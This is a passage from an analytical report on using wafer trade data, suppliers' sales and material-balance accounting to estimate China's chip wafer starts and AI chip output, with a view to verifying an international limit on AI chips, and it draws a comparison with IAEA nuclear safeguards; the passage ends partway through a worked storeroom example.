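*Domestic deliveries* here means all blank wafers that the country's wafer makers ship, including exports. A wafer shipped from Xi'an to Seoul therefore counts once as a domestic delivery and once as an export, and the two cancel out.

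| Term | Public data for China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Imports | Customs statistics | Chip wafers share a heading with other goods |
| Domestic deliveries | Figures from some listed wafer makers | No national total |
| Exports | Customs statistics | Mostly solar wafers |
| Growth in stocks | No national figure | Fabs rarely disclose numbers of wafers |
| Other uses | No national figure | Only hints, from sales of test wafers |

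### One customs heading for chips, solar panels and chemicals

Customs services classify goods by Harmonized System (HS) codes, whose first six digits are the same in every country. Blank wafers belong to heading 3818, which covers chemical elements "doped for use in electronics" in the form of discs or wafers, along with doped chemical compounds. (Doping adds traces of another element to change how well a material conducts electricity.) The heading has only one six-digit code, 381800, so international trade statistics combine 300mm wafers with smaller ones and with the thin silicon squares used in solar panels.

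China imported $3.89 billion of these goods in 2025, according to the data vendor TradeInt's *China Import Data for Doped Semiconductor Wafers Under HS Code 381800*. Its example companies from the shipping records are a SUMCO subsidiary, an Indian solar manufacturer and a Thai supplier of specialty chemicals.

If all the imports under the code had been chip wafers at the industry's average price, $3.89 billion would have bought the equivalent of 3.4 million 300mm wafers a month. China also has 200mm fabs, whose capacity SEMI expected to pass 1.7 million wafers a month by 2026, according to the trade outlet ijiwei. That equals about 0.8 million 300mm wafers. On that assumption about the imports, they alone would have filled 85% of the country's combined 300mm and 200mm capacity. Chinese wafer makers sell far too many wafers for that share to be right, so a large part of the imports must have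 been products other than chip wafers.

Exports are even more misleading. In 2023 China exported $6.38 billion of goods under the code and imported $2.63 billion, according to TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)* (2024). Subtracting exports from imports would therefore give a negative figure for the wafers left for China's fabs. This is because the exports include solar wafers, for which Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia were the largest markets. Statista's *Value of silicon wafer imports and exports in China* gives an average price of $0.97 for the wafers that China sent to Vietnam in 2022.

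Solar wafers have become much cheaper since. In March 2026 they cost between 0.98 and 1.33 yuan each, according to GMT8 Press' *The center of gravity of silicon wafer prices has shifted downwards* (2026). Xi'an Eswin earned an average of about 319 yuan (roughly $45) for each 300mm wafer it sold in the first nine months of 2026. That is about the price of 240 to 330 solar wafers, so you could learn almost nothing about chips from a count of pieces under the combined code.

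### What China's new codes separate

China improved its statistics on 1 January 2026, when a tariff plan from the State Council's tariff commission, 国务院关税税则委员会 (2025), took effect. Each country can add digits to the six-digit code. China already used its extra digits to divide single-crystal silicon wafers by diameter, and the plan added a thickness criterion. The table is based on a summary by the Chinese law firm Global Law Office, published by CTILS.

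| Code until 2025 | Code from 2026 | Diameter | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3818.0011 | 3818.0012 | Up to 15.24cm | Over 220 micrometres |
| 3818.0011 | 3818.0013 | Up to 15.24cm | Up to 220 micrometres |
| 3818.0019 | 3818.0014 | Over 15.24cm | Over 220 micrometres |
| 3818.0019 | 3818.0015 | Over 15.24cm | Up to 220 micrometres |

A new 300mm wafer is about 775 micrometres thick and a 200mm wafer about 725 micrometres, while solar wafers are usually thinner than 200 micrometres. Code 3818.0014 should therefore contain the blank wafers that matter to a verifier and very few solar wafers. No 2025 figure exists on the same basis, so an analyst can't make a like-for-like comparison with the previous year until 2027.

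A thickness test may not remove every anomaly from the trade data. The European Union has a separate code for rectangular wafers up to 200 micrometres thick, which it describes as photovoltaic. In the first quarter of 2026, EU imports under that code cost about €25 a kilogram and exports about €400, according to The Trade Hub. Ordinary solar wafers are unlikely to account for both prices. China's and Europe's thresholds also differ, so a square wafer 210 micrometres thick would count as a solar wafer under China's test but not under Europe's.

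China's public trade statistics stop at eight digits, and at that level code 3818.0014 still combines 200mm and 300mm wafers. Importers declare a ten-digit code that separates them. The ten-digit codes in HTSHub's *2025 China HS CODE* (2025) divide wafers by diameter at 20.32cm and 30.48cm, exactly 8 and 12 inches. Wafers are slightly smaller than their nominal sizes in inches, so 200mm wafers belong in the band below 20.32cm and 300mm wafers in the band between 20.32cm and 30.48cm.

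Weight offers a way around this. The units for the 300mm band are both kilograms and pieces, according to Treayo's *What is the China import tariff for HS 3818001420*. From the thickness of the wafers and the density of silicon, a 300mm wafer should weigh about 128 grams and a 200mm wafer about 53. Suppose that imports under 3818.0014 in one month came to a million wafers weighing 100 tonnes, an average of 100 grams each. If *x* is the share of 300mm wafers, then

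**128 × *x* + 53 × (1 − *x*) = 100**

and *x* is 63%, which gives about 630,000 300mm wafers and 370,000 200mm wafers. The method needs published totals for both weight and pieces, and it assumes that importers declare the net weight without packaging. But it doesn't need a price, which was the largest source of error in the estimate for South Korea from Siltronic's revenue.

### Two records of the same trade

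Every international shipment should appear in trade records twice, as one country's export and another's import. A verifier could use Japan's or Taiwan's records to check China's, or to replace them if China stopped publishing. TrendEconomy's 2023 figures show how closely exporters' and importers' records matched.

| Trade under code 381800 | Importer's figure | Exporter's figure | Importer's figure compared with exporter's |
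|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | $868 million | $681 million | 27% higher |
| Taiwan to China | $472 million | $509 million | 7% lower |
| China to Thailand | $1,460 million | $1,290 million | 13% higher |
| China to Malaysia | $1,080 million | $999 million | 8% higher |

Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance. This would explain a difference of a few percent, but hardly 27%, because wafers are light for their value.

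Transit through other places is a more likely cause. If a Japanese company sends wafers to a warehouse in Hong Kong and a Chinese fab later buys them, Japan may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Japan, where the wafers were made. But Hong Kong's exports under the code were only $165 million in 2023, so even if all of them had been Japanese wafers on their way to China, they would not quite have covered the $187 million gap. Resale through Taiwan could also have contributed, since it would raise China's figure for Japan and lower its figure for Taiwan, which is the pattern in the table.

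The figures also depend on who compiles them. OEC's *Chemical element/compound wafers doped for electronic* puts China's 2023 imports at $2.48 billion, 6% lower than TrendEconomy's figure, and its exports at $7.02 billion, 10% higher. TrendEconomy's 2023 data doesn't include South Korea as a reporting country, so China's figure of $378 million for imports from South Korea can't be checked there against South Korea's own export figure.

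### How many wafers Chinese makers supply

Eswin sold 8.3 million 300mm wafers in the first nine months of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, according to *西安奕材三季报扭亏为盈！AI需求拉动12英寸硅片供需趋紧 涨价订单锁定2027年量价* in *Securities Times* (证券时报). The newspaper describes Eswin as the largest supplier of 300mm wafers in China and the sixth largest in the world. Those wafers total about 909 million square inches, or 8.6% of SEMI's total for the same period.

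It would be wrong to call this missing output, because Eswin may be one of SEMI's unnamed contributors, and Hashimoto's remark about missing Chinese data doesn't settle the question. The answer has a noticeable effect on the growth figures:

- If SEMI already counts Eswin, the company's extra sales made up about a third of the growth in worldwide shipments between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.
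- If SEMI doesn't count it, adding Eswin to both quarters raises that growth from 13.4% to 16.7%.

NSIG, the other large Chinese producer with useful figures, could make 850,000 300mm wafers a month in 2025, up from 650,000 the year before. Its sales volume rose by 26% and its average price fell by 8.8%, but it published neither the number of wafers nor the price. Its 300mm revenue was about 2.46 billion yuan. At Eswin's average price, that would be 7.7 million wafers in the year, or roughly 640,000 a month. At 400 yuan each, it would be about 510,000 a month. The worldwide average price would roughly halve the first estimate, but Eswin's price is probably the better guide because NSIG describes fierce price competition in China.

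Together, the two companies therefore seem to deliver 1.4 million to 1.6 million 300mm wafers a month. That is equivalent to 13% to 15% of SEMI's total, if NSIG's sales in 2026 have stayed near their 2025 level. NSIG names three other Chinese producers, TCL Zhonghuan, Lion Microelectronics and GRINM, among its competitors in 200mm wafers, and some of its rivals also make 300mm wafers.

These volumes are consistent with Hashimoto's belief that China's memory makers mostly use Chinese wafers, although he admitted that SUMCO lacked complete information there. Eswin is the largest or second-largest supplier of 300mm wafers to China's leading memory makers, according to 证券时报. Fabs still rely on imported wafers for more demanding products, and NSIG reports a shortage of mid-range and high-end Chinese-made wafers.

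Imports become a worse measure of fab activity as domestic wafer supply grows. Eswin sold about 450,000 more wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If all of them had replaced imports, imports would have fallen by the same number without any change in chip production. Import data alone would have shown an apparent slowdown equal to 14% of China's 300mm capacity.

The same shift can distort worldwide statistics. Hashimoto told analysts in November 2025 that China was now making its own chips at 28 and 40 nanometres, and that this had reduced what SUMCO's customers could sell there, according to the transcript from Alpha Spread. When production of a chip moves from a Taiwanese fab that uses SUMCO's wafers to a Chinese one that uses Eswin's, the number of wafers started worldwide may not change, but SEMI's total would fall if it didn't include Eswin's shipments.

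Eswin plans to have capacity for 1.8 million to 2 million wafers a month by 2029, enough to supply more than half of the 300mm capacity China's fabs have in 2026. This weakens the case for using wafer records in verification, because Eswin, in Xi'an, is under the same government as the fabs, unlike a foreign seller.

### Fabs in China that belong to foreign companies

According to the figures NSIG cites, fabs in China can process 3.21 million 300mm wafers a month, and Chinese companies own about 2.5 million of that capacity. Foreign companies own the other 0.7 million, or 22%. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing.

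An agreement limiting production on a country's territory would cover all of these fabs. An analyst judging the strength of China's own chip industry would want to exclude them, but customs statistics don't show which fab an imported wafer is for. Even with an exact national total, the analyst would have to guess how busy the foreign fabs are and subtract their share. If those fabs could be running at anywhere from 60% to 100% of capacity, the result for Chinese-owned fabs is uncertain by about 280,000 wafers a month, or 11% of the Chinese-owned fabs' capacity.

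Foreign ownership of fabs also makes wafer suppliers' sales figures harder to interpret. Eswin's customers include Samsung, TSMC, Micron and Kioxia, and it began supplying small quantities of test wafers to SK Hynix in 2026. A sale to Samsung is an export if the wafers go to South Korea, but a domestic delivery if they go to Samsung's fab in Xi'an, Eswin's home city. A list of sales by the customer's nationality would put both under South Korea.

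Eswin's exports can't be negligible, because a change in China's export tax refunds was the main reason its losses before one-off items narrowed more slowly than its revenue grew. It is less clear how many of its wafers leave China.

A company with fabs in several countries can also move blank wafers between them. If Samsung bought wafers for a South Korean fab and later sent them to Xi'an, China would record an import in a month when no wafer maker had delivered anything. The national balance would still be correct if South Korea recorded the export. But an analyst who used suppliers' accounts to assign wafers to countries would count these wafers in South Korea instead of China.

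### Stocks bought before a cut-off

A government that expects to lose access to foreign wafers has a reason to buy them early. Suppose a country's fabs start 2.4 million wafers a month and half of those are imported. If the fabs also stockpile six months' worth of imports over two years, they buy 7.2 million more wafers than they use, or 300,000 a month.

During those two years, an observer who ignores stocks would estimate starts at 2.7 million a month, 12.5% too high. If imports then stopped, domestic makers would continue to deliver 1.2 million wafers a month, and the fabs would take another 1.2 million a month from the stockpile. The observer would conclude that production had more than halved, although the stockpile would keep it unchanged for six months.

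At $120 per wafer, the stockpile would cost about $860 million, or $430 million a year, which is 11% of the value of China's imports under code 381800 in 2025. The recorded value rose by about $1.3 billion between 2023 and 2025, so purchases on this scale would not stand out.

The import figures can't show whether that rise was itself a sign of stockpiling. Imports grew by 48% while worldwide wafer revenue fell, which gives some reason to suspect it, but there are other possible explanations. The two import figures come from different compilers, the customs code includes solar wafers and chemicals, and China was opening new fabs that needed more wafers.

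The evidence of ordinary commercial stockpiling is better. NSIG describes panic buying throughout the chip industry from 2020 to 2022, during the worldwide shortage. When demand weakened at the end of 2022, fabs cut their target stocks of blank wafers from more than 90 days' use to between 45 and 60. Cutting stocks from 90 days to 45 or 60 within one year would make that year's deliveries fall short of starts by 30 to 45 days' use, an error of 8% to 12%.

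NSIG gave this account to explain why two subsidiaries that make 200mm and smaller wafers had only short-term orders. One of them, Okmetic, is Finnish and sells to fabs around the world, so the numbers aren't specific to China or to 300mm wafers. NSIG also reported that by 2025 fabs' stocks of these smaller wafers had fallen into the lowest tenth of their five-year range. This is evidence against a large hidden reserve of them, at least at the fabs it had in mind. In early 2026, SUMCO still saw weak demand for small wafers because of inventory adjustments, so its customers may have been in a different position.

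None of this shows that Chinese fabs stockpiled blank wafers ahead of export controls, but it doesn't rule that out, because a government could keep a strategic reserve in warehouses that don't appear in any fab's accounts.

### A range for China's wafer starts

The evidence is good enough for a rough estimate of 300mm starts in 2026, beginning with imports.

| Assumption about imports | Low | Central | High |
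|---|---|---|---|
| Annual value under code 381800 | $2.63 billion | $3.89 billion | $3.89 billion |
| Share that is silicon for chips | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Share of that in 300mm wafers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Price per 300mm wafer | $130 | $120 | $96 |
| **300mm wafers a month** | **0.5 million** | **1.4 million** | **2.4 million** |

The values are for 2023 and 2025. The central 65% is the share of China's 2023 imports that came from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all have large makers of chip wafers. The central 80% is 300mm fabs' share of China's combined 200mm and 300mm capacity, by area. The lowest price is the industry average for 2025, and the others are higher because China probably imports better wafers than average. The remaining assumptions are judgements.

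The next table adds the other terms, in millions of 300mm wafers a month.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Domestic deliveries | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Exports | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change in stocks | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Other uses | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| **Starts** | **0.9** | **2.7** | **4.8** |

Domestic deliveries are the sum of Eswin's average for the first nine months of 2026, a range for NSIG that goes up to its full capacity, and an assumed 0.2 million to 0.8 million from other makers. The stock term allows for fabs adding or using up a little less than one month's supply over the year.

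A sizable share of delivered wafers goes to uses other than building chips. Wafers good enough to build chips on were 84% of Eswin's wafer sales by value in the third quarter. The rest were presumably test wafers, which are cheaper and so must make up more than 16% by number. NSIG aims to raise chip-quality wafers to 80% to 85% of its volume within a year or two, so test wafers are probably more than 15% of its volume now.

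If the errors are independent, as in the narrower estimate for South Korea, the range shrinks to 1.7–3.9 million starts a month. The central estimate is 84% of capacity, the low end is 53%, and the high end is impossible if SEMI's capacity figure is right. The wafer evidence is therefore compatible with China's fabs being anywhere from almost half idle to completely full.

Capacity figures alone give a much narrower range than this. SEMI sells regional figures in its *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026), which tracks more than 400 fabs and production lines worldwide. Assuming that Chinese fabs run at between 70% and 95% of capacity gives 2.2 million to 3.0 million starts a month. But that assumes the utilisation rate, which is what the analyst wants to measure. Individual companies' rates don't settle the national figure either, since SMIC's, for example, doesn't cover the memory makers or the foreign-owned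 fabs. The OECD's warning that capacity data probably understate China's capacity also applies here.

The new customs codes could make the wafer estimate more useful. If weights and piece counts under 3818.0014 determined monthly imports to within 100,000 300mm wafers, the estimated range for wafer starts would narrow to 2.2–3.4 million. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from wafers that never cross a border.

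## Can wafer deliveries reveal how many AI chips are made?

Even an exact count of China's wafer starts would not show how many AI chips its fabs produced. A 300mm wafer can carry AI processors, phone processors, memory or display drivers. To estimate AI chip output, an analyst needs to know how many wafers the fabs used for AI chips, how large each die is and what share of the dies work.

### From a wafer to a processor

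A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a round wafer:

**dies per wafer = π*d*² ÷ 4*S* − π*d* ÷ √(2*S*)**

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and *S* is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Large AI processors often use dies of around 800 mm², close to the maximum that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. For dies of that size on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies.

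The *yield* is the share of dies that work. If it is 50%, a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with 65 dies, makes 10,000 × 12 × 65 × 0.5 = 3.9 million working dies a year. The table shows how that figure changes with die size and yield.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | 30% yield | 50% yield | 80% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 143 | 5.1 million | 8.6 million | 13.7 million |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 2.9 million | 4.8 million | 7.7 million |
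| 800 mm² | 65 | 2.3 million | 3.9 million | 6.2 million |

The same 120,000 wafers a year can therefore produce anything from 2.3 million to 13.7 million good dies. Die size also affects yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and yield equals *e*<sup>−(die area × defects per unit area)</sup>. A process that yields 50% at 800 mm² would yield 71% at 400 mm², so halving the die area would give about three times as many good dies. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty section and sell the rest of the die as a slower product, so yield depends on which dies they count as good.

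Huawei's Ascend 910C processor, for example, contains two dies, each about 665 mm² by outside estimates. Neither Huawei nor its manufacturer, SMIC, publishes the yield, so outsiders have to assume a range. At yields of 30% to 60%, 10,000 wafer starts a month would produce 2.9 million to 5.8 million good dies a year, enough for 1.4 million to 2.9 million processors before any packaging losses.

A count of processors is also a poor measure of computing power. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives an estimate that the 910C has 60–70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running language models. It has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 in FP4, a low-precision format for AI calculations. Like the 910C, the B300 contains two large dies, so similar areas of silicon can provide very different amounts of computing power.

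### A small programme and the errors around it

A programme that starts 10,000 wafers a month uses about 3.3 MSI a quarter, or 0.09% of world shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares this amount with some of the errors and changes in wafer statistics.

| Error or change | Wafers | Equivalent production at 10,000 starts a month |
|---|---|---|
| One month's change in stocks, in a country starting 1 million wafers a month | 1,000,000 | 8.3 years |
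| One day's change in stocks in China, at the central estimate of 2.7 million starts a month | 90,000 | 9 months |
| Gap between SEMI's two totals for 2025 | 680,000 | 5.7 years |
| Growth in Eswin's quarterly sales over the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1,340,000 | 11 years |

Suppose a verifier knows everything about the year's wafer use in the country in the first row, except for a possible one-month change in stocks. A programme would have to use more than a million wafers that year, or 83,000 a month, to exceed that uncertainty. That is enough for 32 million good dies at 800 mm² and 50% yield. Over three years the threshold falls to about 28,000 wafers a month, which is still nearly three times the size of the example.

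An agreement might allow far fewer chips than that. A state secretly making 100,000 single-die processors a year would need about 3,100 wafers, which is how many China's fabs start in about 50 minutes at the central estimate.

AI chip production can grow without changing wafer deliveries, because a fab can switch a production line from phone processors to AI processors and keep buying the same number of blank wafers. The two products can use the same type of wafer. A forecast in SUMCO's *2025年12月期第2四半期 決算説明会* (2025) divides demand for leading-edge logic wafers between data centres and PCs, smartphones, and a group that includes consumer, industrial and automotive products. Deliveries of the most advanced wafers are therefore evidence of advanced logic production, but not of which chips a fab is making.

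### The other silicon in an AI server

Most of the silicon in an AI server is outside the processor dies. Hashimoto told analysts that one AI server used two 300mm wafers, according to SUMCO's *Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). If the server has eight processors with one 800 mm² die each, those dies take about a quarter of a wafer at 50% yield, or 12% of the two wafers. With two dies in each processor, the share would be about 25% if the server still used two wafers. Memory, interposers and the server's other chips account for the rest.

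High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM dies, needs three times as many 300mm wafers as mainstream DRAM for the same storage capacity, according to SEMI figures in Xi'an Eswin's draft prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025). The prospectus attributes this to lower yields, complex stacking and larger dies.

But a growing supply of HBM doesn't necessarily increase wafer deliveries. A memory maker can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, which yields less memory per wafer but requires no extra blank wafers. In May 2024 Hashimoto said that HBM was taking capacity away from other DRAM and that its growth was not yet having an immediate effect on wafer demand (SUMCO's May 2024 briefing). He also described strong growth in logic and DRAM for AI. Yet world deliveries fell by 2.7% that year, so an analyst who used SEMI's total to track AI chip production would have wrongly concluded that it was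 falling.

Bonding has the opposite effect, since it raises wafer use without adding chips. Manufacturers join wafers together to build some of the newest devices, and SUMCO's February 2025 slides estimate how many each type needs:

- Advanced logic with its power wiring on the back uses two or three wafers. Moving the power wiring there leaves more room for signals on the front, but the manufacturer has to thin the wafer and bond it to another for support.
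- Flash memory uses two, one for the memory cells and one for the circuits that control them.
- HBM uses a DRAM wafer for each layer of the stack, typically 8 to 12, plus a logic wafer for control. Each set of wafers yields many stacks.

A logic fab that adopted this kind of power wiring could need 20,000 or 30,000 blank wafers a month to make as many processors as it used to make from 10,000. An analyst who assumed one blank wafer per product wafer would then overestimate the fab's output by a factor of two or three.

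Interposers add to the demand. Hashimoto said in August 2024 that they already used more than "several 10K worth of wafers" and that he expected significant growth, but he didn't say what period the figure covered. Fabs can make interposers on old equipment, so a rise in wafer use at a plant that can't produce advanced logic may still be connected with AI.

### Where the figure of a million wafers came from

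In October 2026, 证券时报 reported that AI-related uses would need more than a million advanced wafers a month in 2026, over 10% of world demand for 300mm wafers. The newspaper names no source for the million-wafer figure, but it credits SUMCO with the preceding estimate, that an AI server needs 3.8 times as much 300mm silicon as a general-purpose server.

The claim probably comes from SUMCO's May 2024 briefing, which contains both numbers in similar form. Hashimoto said that AI servers used "close to 4 times more silicon", and that demand for leading-edge wafers in servers would exceed a million a month. But his forecast of a million was for 2027, not 2026, and appears to cover all servers. He put consumption at the time at about 800,000 wafers a month, and an analyst at the briefing took AI servers' share to be around 300,000. SUMCO may have published a newer forecast since, but whoever relayed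 the claim seems to have presented a figure for all servers as a figure for AI.

The estimate of a million wafers a month also looks high compared with Hashimoto's November 2025 figure of 600,000 to 700,000 for all leading-edge demand. Demand would have to grow by 43% to 67% in about a year to reach a million in 2026. In August 2025, he said servers' use of leading-edge logic wafers was growing by around 16% a year (SUMCO). Demand has been strong in 2026, and counting interposers and support wafers would raise the total, so the estimate could still be right under a wider definition.

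The claimed share of 300mm demand is plausible if the figure of one million is correct. World shipments of 300mm wafers exceeded 8 million a month in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to SUMCO data in the Chinese research report *受益 AI 需求 半导体硅片行业盈利有望复苏* (2026), and one million would be about 12% of that.

These wafer figures can't be converted directly into a number of processors. If all million wafers were used for processors, they would produce about 390 million good dies a year, assuming 800 mm² dies and 50% yield. If processor dies are only 12% of the silicon, as in the single-die server above, that estimate is about eight times too high.

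Hashimoto explained that SUMCO's server forecast was on an output basis, meaning that it left out wafers lost to poor yields, and that actual wafer use might be higher. Anyone who multiplies such a figure by 50% to allow for faulty dies therefore deducts the losses twice.

### Dies in storage

Finished dies don't have to become processors straight away. A company can keep them for months or years, perhaps because it is short of HBM or packaging capacity. Its output of processors then depends on a stock of dies as well as on current production:

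**dies packaged = good dies made + dies brought in + opening die stock − closing die stock**

Suppose a company makes 3.9 million good dies in one year but can get enough memory to package only 1.5 million. It stores the other 2.4 million. The next year it gets enough memory to package all the stored dies. Assuming one die per processor, its output of AI processors rises by 60%, even though it starts no wafers for them that year.

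Huawei obtained a large stock of dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan for another Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying that company in October 2024, after a TSMC-made die was found in a Huawei processor. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported government officials' estimate that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies, enough for a million Ascend 910C processors. Any that Huawei packaged in 2025 came from wafers TSMC had started months earlier.

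Two million dies of 665 mm² would need about 31,000 wafers, assuming a yield of 80%. That is 0.2% of the finished wafers TSMC shipped in 2025, too few to notice in data on wafer deliveries to Taiwan. The order would not have affected wafer deliveries to China, because the silicon arrived there as finished chips.

### Deliveries as an upper limit

Deliveries are more useful for ruling out a level of production than for measuring it, because a fab can't make chips from silicon it doesn't have. For any period,

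**good dies ≤ (opening stock + wafers already in the line + deliveries) × dies per wafer × highest plausible yield**

This avoids some of the worst problems with the material balance, because a verifier doesn't need to know the closing stock, how many wafers went to other uses, or how many carried phone chips. Leaving those out can only make the calculated upper limit too high, so if that limit is below the permitted number, the state has complied, whatever it did with its wafers.

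The upper limit that wafer deliveries place on AI chip production is usually too high to be useful. The central estimate for China's deliveries, after subtracting exports, is 3.2 million 300mm wafers a month. If every wafer carried 800 mm² processors at 50% yield, China could make 1.2 billion good dies a year, not counting any made from wafers already in stock at the start. An agreement would probably permit fewer than that, so the limit could not show that China was complying.

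Counting only wafers suitable for AI chips lowers the upper limit on how many chips could be made. SUMCO forecast in May 2024 that chipmakers would use an average of 570,000 to 580,000 leading-edge epitaxial wafers, the kind used for advanced logic, each month in 2025. The table compares that figure with all 300mm wafers, again assuming 800 mm² dies and 50% yield and leaving out opening stocks.

| Wafers counted | Wafers a month | Upper limit on good dies a year |
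|---|---|---|
| All 300mm wafers worldwide, late 2025 | 8 million | 3.1 billion |
| Leading-edge epitaxial wafers worldwide, 2025 forecast | 575,000 | 220 million |

The narrower count lowers the limit by a factor of 14. It might also be fairly easy to obtain, because few companies make these wafers. In 2024 SUMCO said it had more than half the market for wafers used at 7 nanometres and finer, and Hashimoto named Shin-Etsu as its only key competitor in leading-edge wafers. Very few chipmakers could use them for the most advanced logic, so a verifier would also have few buyers to check.

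SUMCO's total shipments would not be a good substitute for a separate count of leading-edge wafers. Although SUMCO was the main supplier of these wafers, they made up only about 20% of its 300mm revenue in late 2025, according to Alpha Spread.

The narrower count is harder to make complete for China. By October 2026, Eswin was supplying wafers for advanced logic in volume, according to 证券时报, although Hashimoto had said in 2024 that Chinese wafer makers were "not at all competitive" in leading-edge wafers. Epitaxial wafers made up at most 31% of Eswin's sales by value in the third quarter and a smaller share by number, because they are its most expensive type, which implies fewer than 340,000 a month. Counting only those wafers would cut Eswin's part of the limit by more than two-thirds, but they could still carry up to 130 million large processor dies a year.

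Most of those wafers probably carry something other than AI chips. Eswin's prospectus lists display drivers and some flash memory among the uses of epitaxial wafers, along with logic. The Chinese industry standard it uses for "advanced" epitaxial wafers covers logic from 65 to 14 nanometres, which is older than the 7-nanometre process that SMIC uses for Huawei. A verifier would need a narrower definition of which wafers to count, but not so narrow that a fab could avoid being counted by using slightly worse wafers and accepting a lower yield.

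How informative the limit is depends on how many chips an agreement allows. Suppose a country has one advanced fab, with 10,000 suitable wafers in stock or already in the line, and receives 5,000 more each month. Over a year it has at most 70,000 wafers. Even with perfect yield, they would give about 4.5 million dies of 800 mm². If the agreement allows 5 million, wafer records alone show that the fab stayed within it. But if the agreement allows only 100,000, the same records can't rule out production of about 45 times that number.

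The limit also becomes useful when deliveries stop. A fab that normally starts 10,000 wafers a month and has 60,000 left in storage can make at most 3.9 million more dies of this size, plus those on wafers already in the line. This holds only if the fab can't get blanks elsewhere, so the verifier must be confident that it has no other source, such as a domestic wafer maker or a government reserve. The limit applies only to new dies, so it would not have covered the two million that Huawei obtained from Taiwan.

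## Which additional records would make an estimate reliable?

A fab's production software records wafer starts by logging each lot of wafers as it enters the line. A verifier would need little else if it could trust that log, but a government hiding production could order the fab to falsify it, so the verifier also needs the other terms of the material balance as a check.

### A record for each unknown

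| Unknown | Record that would supply it | Who holds it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing stock | Count of blank wafers by diameter and type | Chipmaker | Inspectors count a random sample of boxes |
| Consignment stock | Supplier's stock ledger, by location | Wafer maker or warehouse operator | Compare with the wafers in the building |
| Deliveries and postponements | Dispatch notes, delivery schedules and contract amendments | Wafer maker, trading house and carrier | Compare with the fab's receipts |
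| Other uses | Log of test wafers, resales and returns | Chipmaker | Compare with invoices from reclaim firms and buyers |
| Scrap | Log of wafers rejected in the line | Chipmaker | Inspect scrapped wafers before disposal |
| Starts | Log of lots released into the line | Chipmaker | Follow random lots through the machines' own logs |

Even rough stock counts would greatly improve an estimate of how busy a fab is. If a fab holds two months' supply and each count may be wrong by 5%, or 0.1 months' use, the error in the change in stock is about 0.14 months' use. The estimate of a quarter's starts would then be off by less than 5%. The count has to include outside warehouses and consignment stock as well as the fab's own storeroom.

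Delivery schedules help explain changes in deliveries. If a fab's deliveries fall by 25% and it says it has postponed them, its supplier should have an amended contract with the new dates. If there is no amendment and the fab is still busy, the verifier should check whether the fab is getting wafers from another source.

Test wafers are harder to account for because fabs reuse them. The log should record when each wafer enters and leaves the test pool, rather than each use. Reclaim firms' invoices provide an outside check only if the fab sends its wafers out for repolishing.

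A fab could hide wafers by overstating its scrap. If it started 285,000 wafers in a quarter, lost 1% of them and reported losing 2%, it could hide 2,850 wafers, which could carry about 93,000 working dies of 800 mm² at 50% yield. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would address the same problem with finished chips by treating broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. A similar rule could cover scrapped wafers.

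It is difficult for a fab to falsify its log of wafer starts convincingly, because an advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps and the machines keep records too. An inspector could choose 20 lots at random and ask to see the processing history of each. The fab would have to falsify thousands of entries consistently to pass off AI processors as phone chips.

These records would also improve the national estimate for China. With good customs data, the range for 300mm starts in 2026 was 2.2–3.4 million a month. If Chinese wafer makers also reported their deliveries to within 50,000 wafers a month, the range would narrow to about 2.4–3.0 million. Knowing the change in stocks and the other uses as precisely would narrow it to roughly 2.5–2.9 million.

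### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, partly by keeping a material balance for each facility. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the method.

Each account covers a *material balance area*, such as a plant or part of one, where the operator can measure what enters, leaves and remains. The *material balance period* runs from one physical stock count to the next. The operator takes the count, and IAEA inspectors verify it at the same time or soon afterwards. The closing count becomes the opening count for the next period.

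Between counts, the operator maintains a *book inventory*, which is the last physical count plus everything recorded as arriving and minus everything recorded as leaving. The difference between the books and the new count is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

**MUF = (opening count + increases − decreases) − closing count**

A positive MUF means there is less material than the books show. For separate items, such as fuel assemblies, it should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For powders, liquids and gases, the IAEA expects some difference because no measurement is exact. To judge whether a difference is larger than measurement error would explain, the IAEA combines the uncertainties of all four terms into one figure, σ<sub>MUF</sub>.

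The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% when closing the balance at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate waste store. If a reprocessing plant handled 800kg of plutonium in a period, 1% would be 8kg, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Accounting alone therefore can't rule out diversion at a large plant, and the IAEA also uses cameras and seals.

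If a government kept a strategic reserve of wafers, inspectors could count the boxes once, seal the store and later check only that the seal was intact.

### A fab with 1,500 wafers missing

Suppose a fab treats its storeroom as a material balance area and counts its blank wafers every quarter.

| Storeroom account | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 120,000 |
| Deliveries | +310,000 |
| Wafers started | −285,000 |
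| Moved to the test-wafer pool | −22,000 |
| Broken, returned or resold | −3,000 |
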